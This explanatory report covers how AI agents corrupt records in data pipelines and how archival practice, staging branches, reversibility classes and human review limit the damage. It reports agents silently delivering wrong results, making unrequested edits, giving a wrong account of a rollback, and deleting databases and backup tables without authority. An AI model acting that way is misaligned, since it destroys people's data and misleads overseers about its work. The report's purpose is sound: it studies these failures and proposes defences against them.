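Yan and colleagues also measured how often an agent's failures look like successes. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 data analysis tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem. These made up 41.8% of all the results the agent delivered. The most common fault was selecting the wrong data or the wrong part of it. The rate should be lower for routine nightly jobs, because the test tasks were demanding analytical questions.

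### A ledger taken apart and put back together

The most detailed measurements of damage to documents come from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research introduced in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. It has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments), five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks do not require.

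Grading an edit normally requires someone to write out the correct result. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that a second edit can reverse. In one test, they asked the model to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session where the model had no memory of the first, they asked it to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content must come from one of the two steps, although the method cannot show which.

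Ten of these round trips make a run of 20 interactions. The reconstruction score after k interactions is RS@k = sim(s, ŝ), where s is the original document and ŝ is the version that comes back. A separate program for each domain computes sim from the content, as a similarity between 0 and 1 that the paper reports as a percentage. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kilograms leaves the score unchanged.

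The researchers tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

After 20 interactions, the three best models had degraded the documents by an average of 25%, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the models scoring at least 98, the researchers' threshold for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in 11 of the 52 domains, and no model reached it in more.

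### Rare failures, and harder ones to see

In individual runs, the loss came mostly in sudden drops, which look like a slow, steady decline when averaged. A model would return the document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one round trip. Failures of at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the loss for every model. Better models had these failures later and less often. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip, and 55.2% had one by the tenth. An owner who tests an agent on two or three edits will therefore probably see clean results and learn little about how it will handle the twentieth.

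To separate missing content from altered content, the researchers counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after. Coverage is the share that came back, capped at 1. Deletion loss is 1 − coverage, and corruption loss is coverage − score. Suppose a ledger has 100 entries, 95 come back, and the score is 0.80. The deletion loss is 0.05 and the corruption loss is 0.15, so three quarters of the total loss comes from entries that are present but wrong.

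Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A simple count reveals missing entries but not altered ones. The better models did less damage overall, but a count would miss a larger share of it.

Scores were lower for larger documents, and the gap widened with more interactions. In a separate test in five domains, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 on 1,000-token documents and 90.1 on 10,000-token documents after two interactions. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 and 59.9. Documents also kept losing content in longer runs. GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 over 100 interactions, though the decline slowed towards the end.

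Giving the models tools lowered their scores. Laban and colleagues built a basic harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent, so that four GPT models could read and write files and execute code. Final scores fell by about 6 points on average, and by 3 for GPT-5.4. With the tools, the models had to read two to five times as much text, and they often rewrote files by writing out the text themselves instead of using a program to change them. GPT-5.4 may have lost less because it used code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1.

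### What the figures mean for a real pipeline

After the paper drew wide discussion, Microsoft's research team published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified harness and limited human checking between steps. It repeats the reported degradation of roughly 19–34% for strong models and under 1% in Python, and adds that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. Microsoft sells such systems, and the note gives no figures for how much these measures help.

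Extra checking can do harm. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) let a separate system, Jev, decide whether an agent's spreadsheet was acceptable. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.00% to 66.43% but lowered the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol's from 87.86% to 81.07%. In one case, Jev rejected a spreadsheet because of cells that were supposed to be blank.

Corruption would probably affect less than a quarter of the vaccination register. In DELEGATE-52, the same document passes through the model 20 times, and the model usually rewrites the text each time. The register's agent converts each new entry once, and would probably do so with a program, where models are most reliable. It also repeats the same tasks every night. When the researchers had models repeat one edit instead of rotating through several, final scores were about 20 points higher.

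The register is also harder than the benchmark in other ways. A night's batch of 10,000 entries is far larger than any document in the benchmark, so an agent that rewrote it as text could do worse than these scores suggest. Microsoft describes limited checking as a feature of the test, and the register normally operates that way. The benchmark's percentages do not apply to the register, but the pattern of long clean stretches and occasional large errors could. That is a reason to have an agent write a program that people can review, rather than edit records directly.

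### Results from newer models

The models tested in DELEGATE-52 are now several generations old. The final score in the GPT family rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so current models would presumably score higher. Tests from autumn 2026 use other methods but still find unrequested changes.

In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) gave three office agents 170 tasks that required changing some parts of a file and preserving the rest. Codex, with a model labelled gpt-6-sol, made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but in eight of them it also made a hidden worksheet visible, a minor change that was not requested. No agent passed every check on any of the 50 hard tasks, which involved a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document. This result overstates how badly the agents did, because one failed check fails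 the whole task and an automatic check may reject acceptable wording.

Some of the errors on the medium tasks would be hard to spot. According to its operator, an agent called WorkBuddy replaced a formula for an average with its current result, which is correct now but won't update when the data change. WorkBuddy also updated a payment deadline correctly but dropped the condition that the invoice must be compliant.

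*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) qualifies the good Python results too. It found that many strong models fix bugs but change much more code than necessary. An agent can therefore return a working pipeline script with changes nobody asked for.

Kothari's experiment is the closest match to the register because it tests whether an agent's pipeline still works when data arrive untidily. Eleven models wrote pipelines for 40 tasks. Depending on the model, 86% to 100% of the pipelines passed a single run on clean data. Kothari then replayed the same data with some records late, duplicated or out of order, or with a crash partway through. Of the pipelines that had passed the clean run, the share that now gave a wrong answer without an error ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Mistral's Codestral. For Claude Opus 5 it was 16.7%.

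The original instructions mentioned none of these hazards. Adding a one-paragraph warning about them reduced silent failures to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, although with only 40 tasks the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the warning cut silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%. Its total failure rate therefore fell much less than its silent failure rate, but crashes are still better for record integrity because somebody will investigate them.

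Human engineers did not clearly do better than the models. Four engineers wrote pipelines for five of the tasks without the warning. Of the pipelines that passed the clean run, 57.1% later failed silently, compared with 0% to 68% for the models on the same tasks. The group was small and unpaid, and unlike the models, they had no chance to correct failed attempts. A single person wrote all 40 tasks, and every pipeline ran on the same database engine.

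A warning covers only the hazards its author has thought of. The pipeline that overstated revenue by 59% was following a different prompt from Kothari, which asked it to insert a sale only if the sale was not already present. Kothari had thought this instruction was complete, but it did not cover two copies arriving together. Of the models given the prompt, Sonnet 5 followed it most literally, and 54.4% of its pipelines that passed the clean run then failed silently.

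## What do archives require before they vouch for a record?

Before vouching for a record, archivists establish who has held it since its creation and what each holder did to it. If an accountable keeper can show this for the whole period, custody is unbroken, and archivists presume the record authentic unless they find evidence against it. They cannot swear that its contents are true, because they rarely witnessed the event it describes.

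According to Duranti (2003), an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, this presumption rested for centuries partly on visible features such as seals and signatures, and partly on controls over how offices handled their papers. It also depended on a permanent medium, according to slides on the website of Indonesia's national archives (ANRI, 2021). Updating a database row, unlike scraping a date off paper, leaves no mark unless someone has arranged for one. The keeper of a digital record therefore has to document what paper partly showed by itself.

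### Three packages

The usual model for such a keeper is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS). *Space Data System Practices* (ISO 14721) sets out the model, and its third edition appeared in March 2025. CCSDS, a committee of space agencies, wrote it, but it applies to any archive. The model defines an archive as an organization that has accepted responsibility for preserving information for a particular group of users, so software can be part of an archive but cannot itself be one.

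Information passes through an OAIS in three kinds of package, which CCSDS (2020) described in a public draft of the new edition. The submission package is what the producer sends, such as a clinic's nightly file. The archival package is what the archive preserves, and the dissemination package is what a user receives, such as one patient's vaccination history. The archive may combine several submissions into one archival package or include one submission in many.

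An archival package also contains whatever a reader needs to interpret the bits, known in the model as representation information. For a clinic's date of 03/04/2026, this includes the clinic's practice of writing the day first, which the vaccination register's agent had to guess. An archive would have settled the date format beforehand in a submission agreement, where the two sides fix the format of each delivery and how they will confirm that it is complete. The agreed completeness check would also help with a file that breaks off after 600 of its 800 entries.

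The package also needs five kinds of preservation description information:

| Kind | What it documents | Example for a dose given on 3 April |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Origin, holders and changes | A named clinic sent the entry that evening, and the register's agent converted its date |
| Reference | Identifiers | The entry's permanent number |
| Fixity | Protection against undocumented change | The checksum of the clinic's file |
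| Context | Why the record exists and what it relates to | Second dose of a course, with a link to the first |
| Access rights | Who may read, preserve and pass on the record | The patient's doctor may read it |

Earlier editions attached all five to the bits and their interpretation together. Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues (2019), in *OAIS version 3 draft updates*, explained why the revisers wanted to attach them to the bits alone. An archive may have to update the interpretation as its users' knowledge changes, and under the old scheme each update would have changed the other documentation too. Attaching them to the bits alone also makes it easier for auditors to test specific files. For the register, this means the checksum belongs to the file the clinic sent, however the agent later interprets it.

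### Changes and deletions

OAIS allows an archive to convert records because file formats go out of use. Ideally, the archive keeps both the original package and the new one. The CCSDS draft distinguishes reversible conversions, which require a one-to-one mapping back to the original, from those that may lose information. Even the agent's wrong dates have such a mapping, so anyone who knows exactly what the program did can undo the error.

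Merging two entries can't be reversed this way. For conversions like this, an archive can choose properties that must stay the same and compare them before and after. The register might count the distinct doses. CCSDS treats a match as necessary but not sufficient. If the register merged the entries of two women who share a name and birthday, one woman's doses would move to the other's record, but the number of doses would stay the same.

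The rule on deletion is stricter. An archive may delete a package only under an approved policy, with "no ad-hoc deletions". The policy should require the archive to record what it deleted, why, and who was responsible. Every deletion in the 2025 and 2026 incidents was ad hoc in this sense, including the one Grigorev approved on the spot.

### What an auditor examines

Some archives used to say they complied with the OAIS model although there was no agreed way to check. ISO 16363, which ISO (2025) reissued, lists requirements for auditors to test. Some concern the organization, including its mission, staff, finances and plan for handing over its holdings if it closes. Others cover the handling of records from intake to access, and the rest cover technical and security risks.

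Auditors need documents and logs, not just spoken assurances. The standard defines a procedure as a documented statement of the actions a task requires. A practice is what people or systems do to carry out the procedure. Logs provide evidence of the practice, so an auditor can compare it with the procedure. The auditor then judges what needs improvement, and the archive has to repeat the audit regularly to remain trustworthy.

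One requirement is that an archive preserve the content of its packages. It can prove this by showing every conversion an object has gone through and by linking what it received to what it holds now. The simplest way to keep those links is never to delete a package. APTrust's *4.4.1.1 Content Information preservation* describes how APTrust, a working repository, meets the requirement. Member institutions can delete their files, but APTrust keeps the descriptive record and adds an entry about the deletion. It doesn't currently keep versions of the packages that members deposit, so a pipeline that overwrites nothing would keep more than some real archives do.

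### Events and the agents behind them

Archives commonly write such entries in the form given by the Library of Congress' *PREMIS Data Dictionary for Preservation Metadata, Version 3.0* (2015). Its four kinds of entity are objects, events, agents and rights. An event is something that happened to an object, such as a conversion or a fixity check. An agent, as in ISO 15489, can be a person, an organization or a program. An event can be linked to several agents, each with its own role. Version 3.0 added a field for the version of a software agent. A pipeline needs this field because a provider may replace the model behind an agent at any time.

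PREMIS requires an event entry to include only an identifier, a type, and a date and time. The details, the outcome, and the links to agents and objects are optional. An entry could satisfy the format by recording that a deletion took place at 22:40 on 26 February, without identifying what was deleted or who deleted it. A pipeline should make the links to agents and objects compulsory.

### When archivists presume authenticity

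InterPARES, an international research project that Duranti directs, began in 1999 to work out how archives can preserve authentic digital records. Its first products included two sets of requirements (Duranti, 2001). The benchmark requirements help an archivist decide whether to presume that an organization's records are authentic. The baseline requirements cover the copies an archive makes of records already in its custody.

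Under the benchmark requirements, the organization should have tied each record to its author, date and subject, and controlled who could create, alter or delete it. It should also have guarded against loss, corruption and obsolete technology, and specified which copy is official. Each requirement the organization meets strengthens the presumption of authenticity. If the presumption is too weak, the archivist has to verify the records in other ways, such as by comparing them with copies held elsewhere. The register would do well on authors and dates but poorly on control over changes, since one unsupervised account can rewrite every entry.

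An archive must meet every baseline requirement before it can vouch for a record. It must keep custody unbroken, control its copying, and document when it made a copy, who was responsible, and how the copy differs from the original. By this standard, the register could not vouch for its converted entries, because the agent keeps no account of the conversion.

InterPARES has since turned to AI. *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) presents paradata as the project's answer to the use of AI on records. Paradata is information about the tools and procedures that produced or processed a record, how they operated, and who used them. Unlike metadata, which describes the record, it describes the work done on the record. Researchers in explainable AI study why a tool turned certain inputs into a certain output. Paradata also covers who chose the tool, under what policy, and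 with what effect.

Paradata includes technical material, such as the model's version, test results and logs, and organizational material, such as AI policy, staff training and impact assessments. For systems in which people and AI both act, Duranti recommends recording what the system sensed, how it reached a decision, what it did, and what followed. The links between these matter more than any single item. For the register, the log would have to connect the twenty rows the agent looked at with its decision that a merge had worked. It should also show when and why control passed between the agent and a person. RIMPA's *Responsible Use of AI in Archives* (2025), which draws on the same project, recommends keeping paradata throughout a system's life, because documentation from only the start or end leaves out much of how people used it.

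### Four rules for a pipeline

These requirements translate into four rules that an engineer can apply without running an archive.

The first is to compute a checksum on receipt. In the Austrian Social Science Data Archive's fixity procedure, checksums confirm that a file arrived correctly from its owner (Kaczmirek and Bischof, 2024, *Ensuring long-term data preservation*). This works best if the clinic computes a checksum before sending the file and the register compares it with its own. If only the register computes one, a file damaged in transit will get a valid checksum for its damaged contents.

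Second, nothing may overwrite the original copy. The agent's account has permission to read the clinics' files but not to change or delete them. Keeping the originals takes little storage. If an entry takes up a kilobyte, they add 10 megabytes a night, or 3.65 gigabytes a year.

The third rule is that every transformation produces a new version and an event entry. A merge then marks one database entry as superseded, links it to the other, and keeps both. An agent that merges this way doesn't need permission to delete rows, which closes the gap that least privilege left in the database experiment. The agent could still mark the wrong entries as superseded, or all of them, but a person could use the event entries to reverse that.

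Finally, the pipeline may destroy records only on the authority of a named person and under a retention schedule, which lists each kind of record, how long the organization must keep it, and what happens to it afterwards. The agent may list the records whose retention period has ended, but the named person must approve the list, and the event entry must outlast the records. Neither an instruction to free disk space nor a record's absence from a list of things to keep counts as authority. Many agents in the experiment deleted the backup table because it wasn't on such a list. The schedule must also cover the originals, or the register will hold patients' data for longer than its policy, and possibly the law, allows.

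### One night's entry

This is how the date conversion of 3 April could appear under these rules, with checksums shortened to four characters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | 2026-04-03/step-2 |
| Event type | Date conversion |
| Date and time | 2026-04-03, 23:12:07 UTC |
| Source object | Clinics' files as received, 10,000 entries, checksum 9c40, unchanged |
| Resulting object | Converted batch, version 1, 10,000 entries, checksum e27b |
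| Method | Program convert_dates, version 14, checksum 5d1e; reads month/day/year, writes year-month-day |
| Example | 03/04/2026 became 2026-03-04 |
| Outcome | Completed; 10,000 entries read, 10,000 written, none rejected |
| Agent that performed it | Nightly agent, configuration 31, with the model's name and version |
| Person responsible | M. Holm, register manager |
| Authority | Standing instruction 7, approved by M. Holm on 2 March 2026 |
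| Paradata | Links to the prompt, the log of commands and the rows the agent inspected |

An entry with only the first three lines would satisfy PREMIS. The outcome looks flawless, but anyone who knows that the clinics write the day first could spot the mistake from either the method or the example. The mistake would also be easy to fix, because the entry identifies the untouched originals and the exact program that misread them.

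Software outside the agent's control should fill in the times, counts and checksums, because an agent's own account can be wrong. The Replit agent, for example, was wrong about the rollback. The agent can add its reasons in a separate field. The entries also need storage that reveals later tampering.

### Where the archival model does not fit

Archives change their holdings slowly, and a person can usually read the documentation of each change. If the register recorded a separate event for each of three steps on every new entry, it would produce 30,000 events a night, or almost 11 million a year, and nobody would read them. One event per step per night would come to 1,095 a year but wouldn't show which patients the agent merged. A sensible compromise is to record one event for a conversion that treats all entries alike and a separate event for each merge or deletion, because each merge or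 deletion involves its own judgment.

Comparing procedure with practice is also harder when an agent works out its steps anew each night, because it leaves logs but no documented procedure. If the agent instead writes a program that a person approves, that program can serve as the procedure. The agent can still propose a new version when a clinic rearranges its columns.

The standards also assume that someone answers for the records. ISO 16363 requires an archive to appoint enough staff with suitable skills, which may be difficult for an organization that adopts an AI agent so that nobody has to watch the nightly run. A PREMIS record can list a program as the agent behind an event, but Duranti points out that existing legal frameworks do not treat an AI system as the author responsible for its actions. She leaves open who is accountable when people and AI share the decisions. The entry can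 name M. Holm as the responsible person, but she can hardly answer for merges she had no time to examine.

*国際標準化機構(ISO)による規格*, the National Archives of Japan's list of ISO standards for archives and records management, was updated in March 2026. It includes the 2025 editions of both revised standards and a 2024 report on records in structured data environments, such as databases. No title on the list mentions AI. The CCSDS draft addresses organizations that, like the register, produce information and preserve it in the same system. It warns that preservation may conflict with the rapid production of data, and advises designers to document how they resolved the conflict.

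Custody's most serious limit is that, like a checksum, it cannot show whether a record is correct. With the entry above in place, the swapped date counts as a documented alteration and passes. The new edition comes closer to testing content with its "preservation objectives", which are specific things that users must be able to do with the information. An archive might check that a dataset still yields the same results as it did at intake. The register could run this check on its list of patients due for a dose, but only if someone draws up the first list from the clinics' original files. If the agent draws it up after converting the dates, the wrong dates will pass the test every time.

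## Can an agent's changes be held back until they are checked?

Keeping the clinics' original files makes it possible to correct the swapped dates, but doctors may have relied on those dates for weeks before they are corrected, because the agent's changes take effect as soon as it makes them. With staging, the agent writes its changes separately from the live records, and they reach users only after a person or a program has checked and accepted them.

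### A branch for each night

Bauplan, a data platform company, stages changes on branches, an idea it takes from the version control system Git. Its platform is a lakehouse, which stores tables as files in the cloud and lets people query them like a database. The files never change. A new version of a table consists of new files, and a catalogue lists which files make up each table at a given moment. A branch is a second such list that starts out identical to the main one, so creating it copies no data. When an agent writes to the branch, anyone reading the main list sees no difference.

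Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, describe the procedure for an agent that repairs a failed pipeline. Applied to the vaccination register, it has five steps:

1. The platform opens a temporary branch from the live register.
2. The agent adds the night's 10,000 entries, converts the dates and merges duplicates, all on the branch.
3. A verifier, which is a program that an engineer wrote beforehand, examines the branch and returns yes or no.
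4. If the answer is yes, an engineer reviews the branch.
5. If she approves, the platform merges the whole branch into the live register in one operation. Otherwise the register stays as it was, and the branch remains available for inspection.

The single operation matters because a run usually changes several tables. Suppose the agent updates the table of doses and crashes before it updates the list of patients due for one. Each table is valid by itself, but a doctor who reads both will find that a patient vaccinated yesterday is still listed as due today. With a branch, doctors see both updates or neither. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) also points out that the review in step 4 is compulsory only when the agent's account has no right to merge into the main branch.

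### What Bauplan has shown

Tagliabue and Greco built a prototype and deliberately broke a pipeline by combining incompatible versions of two software libraries. They asked agents based on several models to repair it. Success varied greatly between models, and GPT-5-mini failed, but no failed attempt disrupted the platform. They call this a demonstration of feasibility rather than a benchmark and give no success rates. The fault they chose makes a pipeline crash, so the experiment did not test silent corruption.

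A verifier tests only what its author wrote it to test, so the swapped dates would pass one that checks only row counts and formats. Tagliabue and Greco claim only that agents can introduce silent bugs "no more than humans can".

The platform has since run millions of jobs on hundreds of thousands of branches, according to *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors are at Bauplan or work with it. Creating a branch takes about 80 milliseconds or less in 95% of cases. These figures show that branching works at scale, but they don't measure how many bad changes it has stopped.

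In the same paper, Sheng and colleagues report a gap in the design that they found with a tool that searches a simplified model of the system for forbidden states. A failed run leaves its half-finished branch open. If a second agent starts from that branch and later merges its own work, the half-finished tables also enter the live data. The researchers have not settled on a remedy, because agents can also use branches of branches to avoid repeating work. The register needs only one branch a night, so it could forbid branches of branches.

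Databricks also has a preview product, Genie ZeroOps, that tests an agent's proposed fix on cloned data and applies it once a user approves, according to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026). Conventional databases are less ready. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested databases on work in which agents open many branches, try out changes and compare the results. Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL all failed to complete the test, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), and many systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch. This is a serious obstacle for an agent that explores hundreds of alternatives, but not for a nightly job.

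### Showing the agent what it did

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, stages an agent's changes to the files on a person's computer. The agent sees the files as changed, while the real ones stay as they were. At the end, only the user can commit or discard the changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command created, altered or deleted. If the agent finds something wrong, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.

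Staging cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access. When a command touches a file in an area marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user, who can save the answer as a lasting rule. Users can therefore add permissions as the work proceeds instead of having to foresee them all. Each rule applies to the file, whichever command tries to open it, so an agent cannot get around the rule by rewording the command, as it could with a command filter.

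In 11 test tasks, a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a formatting tool also deleted documentation. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, without being warned to look for trouble. It accepted the result in the other three. In one of those, a script copied a project's source code for deployment and then deleted the original folder, which the agent took to be normal. The changes were still in staging, so a user could have rejected them, but the test involved no human reviewers.

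The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made odd changes easy to spot. The agent tended to catch damage unrelated to its task and miss damage that looked like part of the task. A wrong merge in the register would look like part of the task, so the agent could miss it.

Staging did not hinder routine work. On 112 tasks such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. YoloFS only covers files, so a command to a remote database bypasses it.

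### Messages that wait for the check

If the register's agent also texts patients who are due for a dose, discarding a branch removes a wrong date but does not recall any reminder the agent has already sent because of that date.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's whole task as a transaction, the mechanism databases use to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. Their system, Cordon, sits between the agent and its tools. It makes file changes in a shadow copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which inputs. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks all of this against the user's policy. It then either commits the changes and releases the messages, or discards both.

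Checking an agent's steps together can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to colleagues. Each step is ordinary, but together they may leak the key.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and an unprotected agent broke the policy in all of them. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected another five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon addresses, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle risks they did not foresee. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

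Cordon cannot hold back an action that bypasses it, or recall a message after release. As *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts it, "An email sent cannot be unsent." The sender can only compensate, for example with a correction, which is harder when several agents' actions are interleaved. Few systems offer even Cordon's limited protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

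### Five classes of reversibility

Holding back every action would be slow, so a pipeline needs a way to decide which ones must wait. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting actions by how far someone can undo them. Exact restoration requires that the system has recorded the full earlier state, that the agent's account can write it back without another person's help, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The last column applies the paper's definitions to the register.

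| Class | Which actions belong in it | Suggested policy | Example in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Those that change nothing | Act | Reading twenty rows after a merge |
| R1, restorable | Those that meet all three conditions | Act, then notify | Converting dates on an unpublished branch |
| R2, compensable | Those where a known further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand | Giving new entries permanent numbers, since withdrawing them leaves a gap |
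| R3, hard to recover | Those that need a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to reverse, and changes to access | Ask each time | Deleting live entries that only an administrator can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Those that disclose information or destroy it for good | Never act alone | Texting a patient, or deleting the only copy of a clinic's file |

The class depends on the circumstances as much as on the action. Converting dates is R1 while the result sits on a branch, but the third condition fails once a doctor has acted on a wrong date. Staging therefore keeps work in a class where the agent can safely do it alone. However, R1 means only that the agent can reverse a mistake, so somebody still has to notice it.

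The scheme is a proposal, and its labels depend heavily on judgment. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi later rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the original labels. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded agent runs. Their system would have asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, while a simple rule that separates reading from writing would have done so in 18. Their system needed only nine more approvals than the simple rule across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches came from one choice, which was to treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

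### When undoing a mistake erases good work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's mistake after a colleague had edited the same file. Restoring the file from its saved copy erased the colleague's edit in all eight cases. A more careful method compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. It removed only the agent's edit when the colleague had changed a different paragraph, and left the decision to a person when both had changed the same line.

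The same thing could happen in the register. Suppose the agent merges two women's entries on the night of 3 April and a doctor notices on the morning of 6 April. Restoring the whole register to its state before the merge would separate the entries again, but it would also erase 20,000 entries from the two following nights.

A targeted reversal would change only the two women's entries, and only if they still contained what the agent wrote. In the experiments on SQLite, this kind of reversal restored the right value in all four cases where nobody had changed the row since the agent did, and kept the newer value in the two cases where someone had. If a clerk has already corrected one of the entries by hand, the reversal should stop and leave the matter to a person.

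### What a delay buys

Soft delete is the simplest way to hold back a change, because the deletion goes ahead after a delay unless someone cancels it. Railway does this for volumes, as Abdelwahab describes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When a user deletes a volume, the system marks it with a deletion time, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours. If someone cancels, it restores the volume; otherwise it permanently deletes the data.

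The delay protects data only from deletions made through routes that use it. In the code Abdelwahab shows, the system deletes immediately if the request does not specify a delay or lacks the user's details. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a route with no delay, though Railway has since changed that route. The waiting process also accepts a signal that overrides the delay, and an agent's account should not have permission to send it.

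The delay has to be longer than people take to notice a loss. Among the file incidents where Zhong and colleagues knew whether and when the user noticed, users noticed only later in 10% and never in 8%. If the register vanished late on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay would end on Sunday, before the clinics opened, and the data would be gone unless an administrator had read the email over the weekend. A 72-hour delay would cover an ordinary weekend.

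If a wrong merge removes an entry, no one may notice until the patient's next visit, perhaps a year later. Keeping the merged entries for a year would take only about 15 megabytes at 40 merges a night, but the retention schedule has to allow it.

### What reviewers notice

Most of these methods rely on a person to accept or reject a change, but people who see many approval requests soon stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

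Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

In the randomized study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about, depending on the permission system. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review agent-written code and found that, among those whose approval rate changed noticeably, 65% came to approve more. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

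Human approval probably works better when reviewers get fewer and better questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many of the rejected plans may be unsuitable rather than dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 people made 960 approval decisions. They approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2% with a statement of the combined consequence. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so the clearest benefit came from giving reviewers more information.

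The statement of consequences also takes longer to read, with a median decision time of 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, checking a night's 10,000 entries would take 92 hours, so the engineer who reviews the register's branch cannot examine them all. She could examine 40 proposed merges in 22 minutes if the screen showed both patients' entries side by side and which doses would move.

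## Which checks catch a wrong record whose checksum is right?

The engineer who reviews the register's branch has time to check 40 merges but not 10,000 entries, so programs must check most of the content. Each of these programs compares the data with a reference, such as an expected total, a rule, the original copy or a known answer. It misses an error if the reference contains the same mistake or doesn't cover the affected field.

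### Counts and control totals

If the register held 1,000,000 entries, received 10,000 and merged away 40, it should now hold 1,009,960. A lower figure means rows have disappeared, and a higher one means the agent loaded something twice. The counts used to calculate the expected total should come from the clinics and the event entries rather than from the agent, because an agent that miscounts its merges will also miscount that total.

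*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a pipeline builder with a monitor that looks for sudden changes in the row count or the share of empty fields. The monitor uses fixed rules and never calls a language model, so running it takes almost no compute. It is meant to catch faults such as a filter that drops 95% of the rows without raising an error. Smaller losses are harder to detect. If a clinic's file breaks off after 600 of its 800 entries, the night's total falls by only 2%, so the register needs a separate count for each clinic.

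A control total adds up the values in a field instead of counting rows. Suppose clinics report the sum of the days of the month in their files. For 10,000 doses given on 3 April, the sum is 30,000. If the agent swaps day and month, the register's sum is 40,000, and the fault is visible that night. Errors that offset each other still pass, and so does a wrong merge, because it leaves the dates unchanged.

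A mismatch also doesn't show what caused it. Karayannidis (2026) points out in *Grain Theory* that comparing totals with a source system may expose an error only months later, many steps after the join that introduced it.

### Rules every record must satisfy

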